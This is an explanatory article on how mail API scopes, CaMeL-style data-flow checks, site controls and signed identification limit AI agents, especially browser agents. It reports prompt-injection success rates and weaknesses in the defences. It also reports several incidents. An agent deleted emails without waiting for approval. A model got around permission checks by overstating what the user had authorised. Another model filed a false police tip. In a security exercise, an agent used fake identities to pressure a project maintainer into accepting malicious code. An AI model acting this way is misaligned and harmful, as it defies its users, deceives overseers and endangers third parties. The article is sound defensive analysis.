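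If the claim is true, ChatGPT must have had permission both to search the mailbox and to send from it. `gmail.modify` would have been enough, as would `gmail.readonly` together with `gmail.send` or `gmail.compose`. With `gmail.readonly` alone, ChatGPT could have found the FBI's address, but Gmail would have rejected the request to send the message.

A narrower scope would therefore have prevented the alleged harm for someone who only wanted help finding old emails. Someone who also wanted ChatGPT to answer their landlord would have had to grant a permission that also let it email the FBI, so they would have needed a confirmation step or a limit on recipients.

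### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

The case of Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, is better documented because she described it herself. In February 2026, she asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

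Yue had run the agent the same way on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox contained much more text than the agent could keep in its context, the material a model can work with at one time. The software compressed the earlier material to make room and lost Yue's instruction to wait. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to her computer and ended its processes.

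This was a mistake rather than an attack. Meta says its Rule of Two isn't enough to protect against agents' mistakes. Removing the agent's permission to send would have made no difference either.

Windows Central doesn't report which mail permission the agent held, or which email service Yue used. If it was Gmail, the agent needed `gmail.modify` to move messages to the trash, or the full-mailbox scope to delete them permanently. If it was Outlook, the agent needed `Mail.ReadWrite`.

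The agent needed only `gmail.readonly` or Outlook's `Mail.Read` to make suggestions. If it had been limited to either permission, the server would have rejected every attempt to delete a message, even after the agent lost its instruction. This would have prevented the harm, provided that the agent had no other way into the mailbox.

It would also have made the tool less convenient. Yue apparently wanted the agent to carry out the deletions once she had approved them, which requires permission to change the mailbox. A developer could give the agent a read-only token and give a separate program a token that can change the mailbox. The agent would produce a list, Yue would approve it, and the program would delete only the messages on that list. On Gmail, if the program had only `gmail.modify`, she could recover the deleted messages from the trash.

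Afterwards, the agent told Yue that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting. This may make a repeat less likely, but the rule is text that the model has to retain and follow, whereas a read-only token would limit the agent even if the model lost the rule.

### CaMeL: checking where data came from and where it may go

Scopes determine which functions an app can use. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, also checks the data that an agent passes to those functions. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 idea of having one language model plan the task and another read untrusted text.

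For example, Hana might ask a CaMeL assistant to send her latest invoice to the address in a supplier's email. The assistant would work roughly like this:

1. The planning model receives Hana's request but doesn't see the email. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the address, fetch the invoice and send it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the program.
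3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for the address. If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete Hana's files, this model can't carry it out or pass it to the planning model as a command. But the instruction could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of the supplier's.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source. The invoice also has a label, which records who may read it.
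5. Before sending the invoice, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy could block the message because the address came from an untrusted email, or require Hana to confirm it.

Separating the two models protects the plan, but without the check in the fifth step, the attacker could still redirect the invoice. A Gmail scope can't perform this check.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of how information moves through AI agents, includes a similar example in which a language model extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address keeps its "untrusted" label as the program runs, and the attack fails against the CaMeL-style planner. The paper also proves a noninterference theorem, which limits how changes to some inputs can affect certain outputs. The proof is stronger evidence than a filter's success against a sample of attacks,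 but it applies only to systems that meet the theorem's assumptions.

CaMeL might also have helped in the other two cases. If Yue's request had produced a program that only listed suggestions, nothing in her inbox could have added a deletion step, and the planning model wouldn't have had to fit all her mail into its context. If ChatGPT did find an FBI address in the user's mailbox, a policy could have required confirmation before it wrote to that address. However, CaMeL would not correct a planning model that misunderstood the user and wrote a harmful program, which only a suitable policy could stop.

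### The costs and weaknesses of CaMeL

CaMeL makes an assistant less flexible. If Hana asks it to "do whatever the supplier's email asks", the planning model can't write a complete plan because it can't see the email. Letting the email determine the next steps would remove much of the protection.

Someone also has to write the policies. A policy that requires confirmation for every address taken from an email would interrupt Hana constantly, because people often reply to addresses they have just received. Using two models and an interpreter also takes more programming and more computation than giving everything to one model.

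*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) presents Multi-CaMeL, which extends the design to several agents working together. It also describes two weaknesses that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's software.

The first concerns what a program can reveal by not doing something. A program might set "urgent" to "no", then change it to "yes" if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the value stays "no", and the interpreter may still label it as trusted even though it depends on the email's content. Multi-CaMeL has the same weakness because it uses an extension of the same interpreter.

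The second arises because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an action can depend on private information, so an observer could learn a little from each failure, and more from repeated attempts.

Multi-CaMeL also lets untrusted text influence which of the steps already in the plan are run. If Hana's program sends one reply to complaints and another to compliments, a customer's email necessarily affects which reply goes out. The paper calls this "branch steering". The customer can't add a new step, but could still trigger the wrong one, such as sending a refund form to someone not entitled to a refund.

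CaMeLoT, from September 2026, adds temporal logic, a way to write rules about the order of events. Software can check a plan against these rules before it runs. For instance, a rule could forbid the program from sending an invoice before Hana has approved the recipient. Microsoft's related system, FIDES, also aims to prevent attacks by controlling the flow of information.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* acknowledges that systems like these can protect only the actions they control. If Hana's assistant can also use a browser where she is logged in to Gmail, it can send the invoice from there without CaMeL's interpreter checking the address.

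## Agents that work in a logged-in browser

Scopes don't apply to agents that work in a logged-in browser, because these agents use the user's session cookie instead of an access token. An agent that can read the user's messages this way can also send messages.

Some of these agents run on the user's computer. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome is a browser extension. An agent can also use a browser on its vendor's servers if the user logs in to the site there.

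### One reply by two routes

Suppose Ines's dentist emails to ask whether she can come on Thursday, and her agent tries to answer. The checks it meets depend on how it reaches her mailbox:

| Step | Agent with a `gmail.readonly` token | Agent in Ines's open Gmail tab |
|---|---|---|
| Gets access | Ines sees a consent screen, and Google may have reviewed the app | Ines has already logged in and sees no consent screen |
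| Opens the email | Gmail checks that the token covers reading | Gmail checks that the session is valid |
| Writes a reply | Gmail refuses to create a draft | The agent types in the reply box, and Gmail saves the draft |
| Sends the reply | Gmail refuses with a 403 error | Gmail checks the session and the account's sending limit, then sends the reply |
| Leaves a record | Google can link the requests to the app's client ID | The activity looks like Ines's own |

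A user can tell a browser agent to read their email but not send any. Gmail doesn't receive that instruction and can't enforce it, so the restriction works only as long as the model follows it.

The tab also gives the agent more access than any Gmail scope does. One Google login normally opens Drive and Calendar too, and the agent can change Ines's mail settings. It could even open a consent screen for another app and click "Allow" itself, so the screen wouldn't protect her. The app would then have a token with permission to send, which could keep working after Ines closed the tab. Google might ask for her password before granting the token.

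### How well agents use a computer

These risks would matter less if agents were bad at using a mailbox. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The lab built its own versions of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so the agents don't contact real people through them.

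In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a guide, find receipts in an email account and charges in a bank account, and notice a new email that changes what it should claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, it should ask the user before submitting.

The benchmark gives two scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, explains that full completion counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. A task has about 27 checkpoints on average. The main results, most of them collected by the software vendor Steel.dev, are:

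| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |

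The two results for Opus 5 differ by eight points on full completion, so the test conditions affect the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company used the August version of the tasks, with the authors' later corrections and fixes that Anthropic had reported itself. Astra's score covers only the benchmark's offline subset, which is 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents.

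Even the best agent therefore finishes fewer than half of these tasks, but answering a dentist is a much shorter job. Opus 4.8 already scored 83.5% on an updated version of the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. Current agents are probably skilled enough to send an email through a website.

The failures on long tasks are also a poor safeguard, because an agent can send a message early and then fail at something else. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents it tested handled individual clicks well but lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, and guessed when they should have asked the user. These weaknesses matter a lot if only an instruction to wait keeps an agent from sending.

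Six of the tasks tested whether an agent would pause and ask. Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit on them and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. Six tasks are too few to compare the models reliably, and both are now old, but neither did well.

The researchers also checked some tasks for harmful side effects. In one example, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a code-sharing site, and exposed a secret key stored in one of the files. Nobody had attacked the agent. It published the key by accident while doing the task it was given.

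### How often hidden instructions work

An agent working in an open mailbox meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand people without targeting anyone in particular.

Anthropic's models have become much better at resisting these attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, an attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

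Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5, released in July, across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a very good result, but if each scenario counts as one independent trial, it is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers may also find methods that Anthropic didn't test. Anthropic says Fable 5.1, released in September, matched or improved on its predecessor, Fable 5, in each of the company's own injection tests, which include browser use.

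The security firm Gray Swan runs a broader test, in which it tries 1,804 attacks collected from public competitions. The test covers coding, software tools and graphical interfaces, so it isn't specific to browsers. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these results for an attacker with 15 attempts:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
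|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

With only one attempt, the attack success rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. If these rates held for email, an attacker who sent one message to each of 1,000 people using Opus 5 would succeed against about two of them. If the attacker sent each person 15 different messages, the attack would succeed against about 20 people, or about 200 if they used GPT-5.6 Sol. Email is cheap enough for an attacker to send all 15.

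The comparison between companies isn't entirely even. According to Anthropic, models that were used in Gray Swan's competitions tend to do worse, because contestants often designed attacks for those models. Gray Swan also tested Claude without its safeguards against prompt injection, while other companies' models may have been tested with theirs.

A browser agent's resistance to attacks can depend as much on the product around the model as on the model itself. In an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic let an automated attacker make 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. A developer who builds a browser agent on the same model may not have those safeguards.

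### What still limits a browser agent

Other limits remain when an agent works in a browser, but different people control them:

| Limit | Who enforces it | Who can remove or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily sending limit | The mail service | The mail service; a user can also add accounts |
| Rules on outgoing mail | The mail service, as the organisation has instructed | The organisation's administrators |
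| Automation detection | The site | A developer whose agent resembles a person |
| Confirmations, blocked sites and supervised modes | The agent's vendor | The vendor, and often the user |
| Browser policy | The employer, through the browser or device | Administrators; employees who can log in from their own devices |
| Separate account | The site | The user, by logging the agent in to the main account |
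| Signed identification | The site, if the agent signs its requests | The vendor, by not signing |

#### Limits set by the site

A browser agent is still subject to account-wide limits, such as Gmail's daily sending limit, and to an organisation's rules on outgoing mail, including any Exchange Online rule that restricts a mailbox to certain recipients. It would probably also send more slowly than an agent using an API. At one message a minute, it would need more than eight hours to send the 500 messages that a free Gmail account allows in a day.

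Limits on apps that use an API don't apply to an agent that works in a logged-in browser. An agent that types on X's site avoids the API's block on unsolicited replies, the charge for each post and any spending limit its developer has set. In Slack, a browser agent avoids the limit on reading that applies to some outside apps, but it still can't open a private channel that its user hasn't joined.

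Sites can try to detect automation from how fast someone clicks, what browser they appear to use and where the connection comes from. An agent on Ines's laptop is hard to spot because it uses her normal browser and home internet connection. A browser in a data centre is easier to recognise, but a developer can route its traffic through a residential proxy so it appears to come from someone's home.

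*OSWorld 2.0* provides some indirect evidence of this contest. It used self-hosted websites partly to avoid live sites' bot blocking. It also sent all web traffic through a residential proxy, but doesn't explain why.

Stricter detection would catch more agents but also lock out more people who type quickly or use accessibility software. A mail service has good reason to avoid such lockouts, because someone who loses access to their email may also lose access to the accounts that depend on it.

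#### Limits set by the agent's vendor

A vendor can make its agent ask the user before sending anything. It can also block the agent from certain sites, or offer a supervised mode in which the agent stops when the user leaves the tab. The vendor's software enforces these limits, and the mail service doesn't detect whether they are on.

A step that asks the user to confirm an action is harder to build for a browser than for an API. An API request to send an email specifies the action and the recipients, so software can easily stop it and show the user the details. In a browser, the agent might click a point on the screen or press a keyboard shortcut, and the vendor's software has to work out whether that will send an email or just close a window.

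Anthropic uses two automated checks in Claude's Auto mode. One looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, and the other tries to block dangerous actions, including actions in the browser. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both. The design is sensible, but both checks depend on recognising something suspicious. They could miss a reply sent by mistake to someone with the same name as the intended recipient, because it contains no hidden instruction and may look normal.

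OpenAI's check on unfamiliar web addresses would also offer little protection here, because an agent logged in to a mailbox can send private data by email instead.

Users can often loosen a vendor's controls, and vendors can change the defaults, as Anthropic did with Auto mode. Anyone running an open-source agent can remove the controls. The model may also occasionally get around the controls. Anthropic found examples of this while monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. In rare cases the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks turned off.

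These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the company says the model was trying to finish the user's task. Trying to finish a task could still lead an agent to send an email its user had told it to leave as a draft.

#### Employers' policies and separate accounts

An employer that manages its staff's browsers can block agent extensions, or allow them but keep them off the company's mail site. It also has to stop employees from installing a browser with a built-in agent, such as Comet. These policies cover only company computers, so an employee might still open work email in Comet at home. To prevent that, the employer has to configure the mail service to accept logins only from company-managed devices.

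A separate account gives firmer protection, and anyone can set one up. Ines could create a second mailbox for her agent and automatically forward only her dentist's emails to it. She would log the agent in to that mailbox using a browser profile that has never held her main account's cookie. The agent could read the dentist's messages and reply from its own address, but it couldn't read her bank statements or send mail from her account.

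The site enforces this limit because the second account's session doesn't give access to the first account. This setup comes closer than anything else in the table to separate permissions for reading and sending. However, the agent can still write to anyone from its own address, and the dentist may be confused by a reply from an unfamiliar account. Ines could also undo the protection by logging in to her main account in the wrong window.

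#### Signed identification

Web Bot Auth is a method that lets a website verify which automated service is visiting it. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent's vendor creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
2. The agent signs its requests to a site with the secret key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. If it matches, the site knows that the request came from someone with that vendor's secret key.

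An ordinary browser also tells a site what it is, but any program can copy that description. A signature is much harder to fake.

The signature doesn't show what the user has allowed the agent to do. Gmail could recognise a signed agent in Ines's tab and still let it send. But a site could use the signature to apply its own rules, for example by letting signed agents read messages while hiding the send button from them. That would make reading and sending separate permissions again, even inside the user's session.

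This would work only for agents that sign their requests. If a site gave signed agents less access than people, vendors would have a reason to omit the signature. Sites would therefore need to offer signed agents some benefit, such as fewer interruptions from automation checks, or get better at detecting unsigned ones.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Sites can also forbid agents in their terms. LinkedIn's user agreement covers tools that work through its website, though Google's addendum may not cover them. Whether the law supports such bans depends partly on whether an agent's visit to a site counts as a visit by the user who sent it. The first ruling on this from a US federal appeals court came in a dispute over shopping.

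The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a shopper's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon also claimed that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity said Amazon was trying to stop its customers from using Comet because agents don't look at advertisements.

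The courts have made these decisions so far:

- **March 2026.** A federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity from using its agent on Amazon. The judge found "strong evidence" that the agent broke a federal computer-fraud law.
- **4 August 2026.** The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order. It said the ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.
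- **10 September 2026.** The court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*).

Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that to win under the federal law, Amazon has to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorisation. The appeals court decided that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing the site, because Comet needs a user's direction to shop there.

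In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the appeals court was reviewing a temporary order under two computer-access laws, one federal and one Californian, and the lawsuit continues in San Francisco. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". The ruling makes it harder to sue the company that built the agent, but it doesn't establish that a user's consent overrides a site's terms. A site can still try to block the agent technically or close the user's account.

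The same reasoning would probably apply to email, so if Ines tells Comet to answer her dentist, Ines would be the one accessing Gmail. The reasoning is harder to apply if the agent reads a hidden instruction and sends her tax return to a stranger, because she only directed it to open her mailbox and answer the dentist. A ruling that relies on the user's direction doesn't settle who is responsible when an attacker has changed what the agent does.

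The ruling also affects signed identification. If a vendor faces little legal risk when its agent looks like an ordinary browser, it has less reason to sign the agent's requests, because signed requests are easier to block.

### Agents that contacted strangers without using anyone's account

In two cases from July 2026, agents contacted outsiders while being tested. Neither agent used a permission to send from a person's mailbox or social media account.

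The first involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic was using to generate and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it entered a false tip in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It left the name and contact fields blank (Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*).

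An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip through the Philadelphia police website, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. The site treated the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms.

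The second case comes from the *Incident Report* of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. The report describes a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub, then used fake identities to press one of the project's maintainers to approve it. A maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code.

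AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off the model developers' cybersecurity filters. It had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.

No Gmail or Slack scope could have stopped either agent, because anyone can fill in a public form, and an agent that creates its own accounts doesn't need access to someone else's. A separate mailbox like Ines's would not have helped either. Software that blocked form submissions would have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia. AISI is adding finer controls on the connections that agents can make during its cyber exercises.

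### Do API permissions still matter?

One view is that API permissions become meaningless once an agent has a browser. If Ines connects an assistant to Gmail with `gmail.readonly` and also lets it use her logged-in browser, it can read her mail through the API and send mail through the browser. Gmail will still enforce the scope on API calls, but the scope won't limit what the assistant can do.

An agent might switch from the API to the browser even without an attacker's help. Suppose Ines asks the assistant to answer her dentist and Gmail rejects the API request. A person would probably send the reply from Gmail in the browser instead, and a capable agent may do the same. In the AISI case, the agent kept looking for ways to finish its task, including ways its operators had not intended.

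An agent that controls a whole computer may not need to click. *OSWorld 2.0* examined how models approached its tasks and found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, API requests and files. An agent working this way could use a sending token it found on the computer, and CaMeL's checks would not cover that use.

The other view is that API permissions still restrict the many agents that have no browser. A Slack bot on a company's server has only its token, as does an n8n workflow that sorts mail overnight, unless someone has also given it a password or a cookie. If an agent's only credential is a read-only token for an account, a hidden instruction can't make it send mail from that account.

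Developers also have practical reasons to keep using APIs. A website can change its layout without warning, and customers may be reluctant to hand over a logged-in session. Browser agents can be slow and expensive. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the best run of Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task, while OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes a task. Those were long tasks, and a short reply would cost much less, but a service that handles thousands of emails a day would still have reason to prefer the API.

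A narrow scope can also be useful when the agent has a browser. If someone steals the assistant's tokens from its vendor's servers, a read-only token lets the thief read Ines's mail but not send as her. The thief doesn't get her browser session, because it is on her own laptop.

The first view applies best to general-purpose assistants on personal computers, where the user is usually already logged in to everything, and the second to software that runs on a server and does one job. It is hard to tell which group is larger, because mail services can count the apps that use their APIs but can't reliably count agents that look like people. An agent can also move from one group to the other without any change to its token, for example if Ines installs a browser extension.
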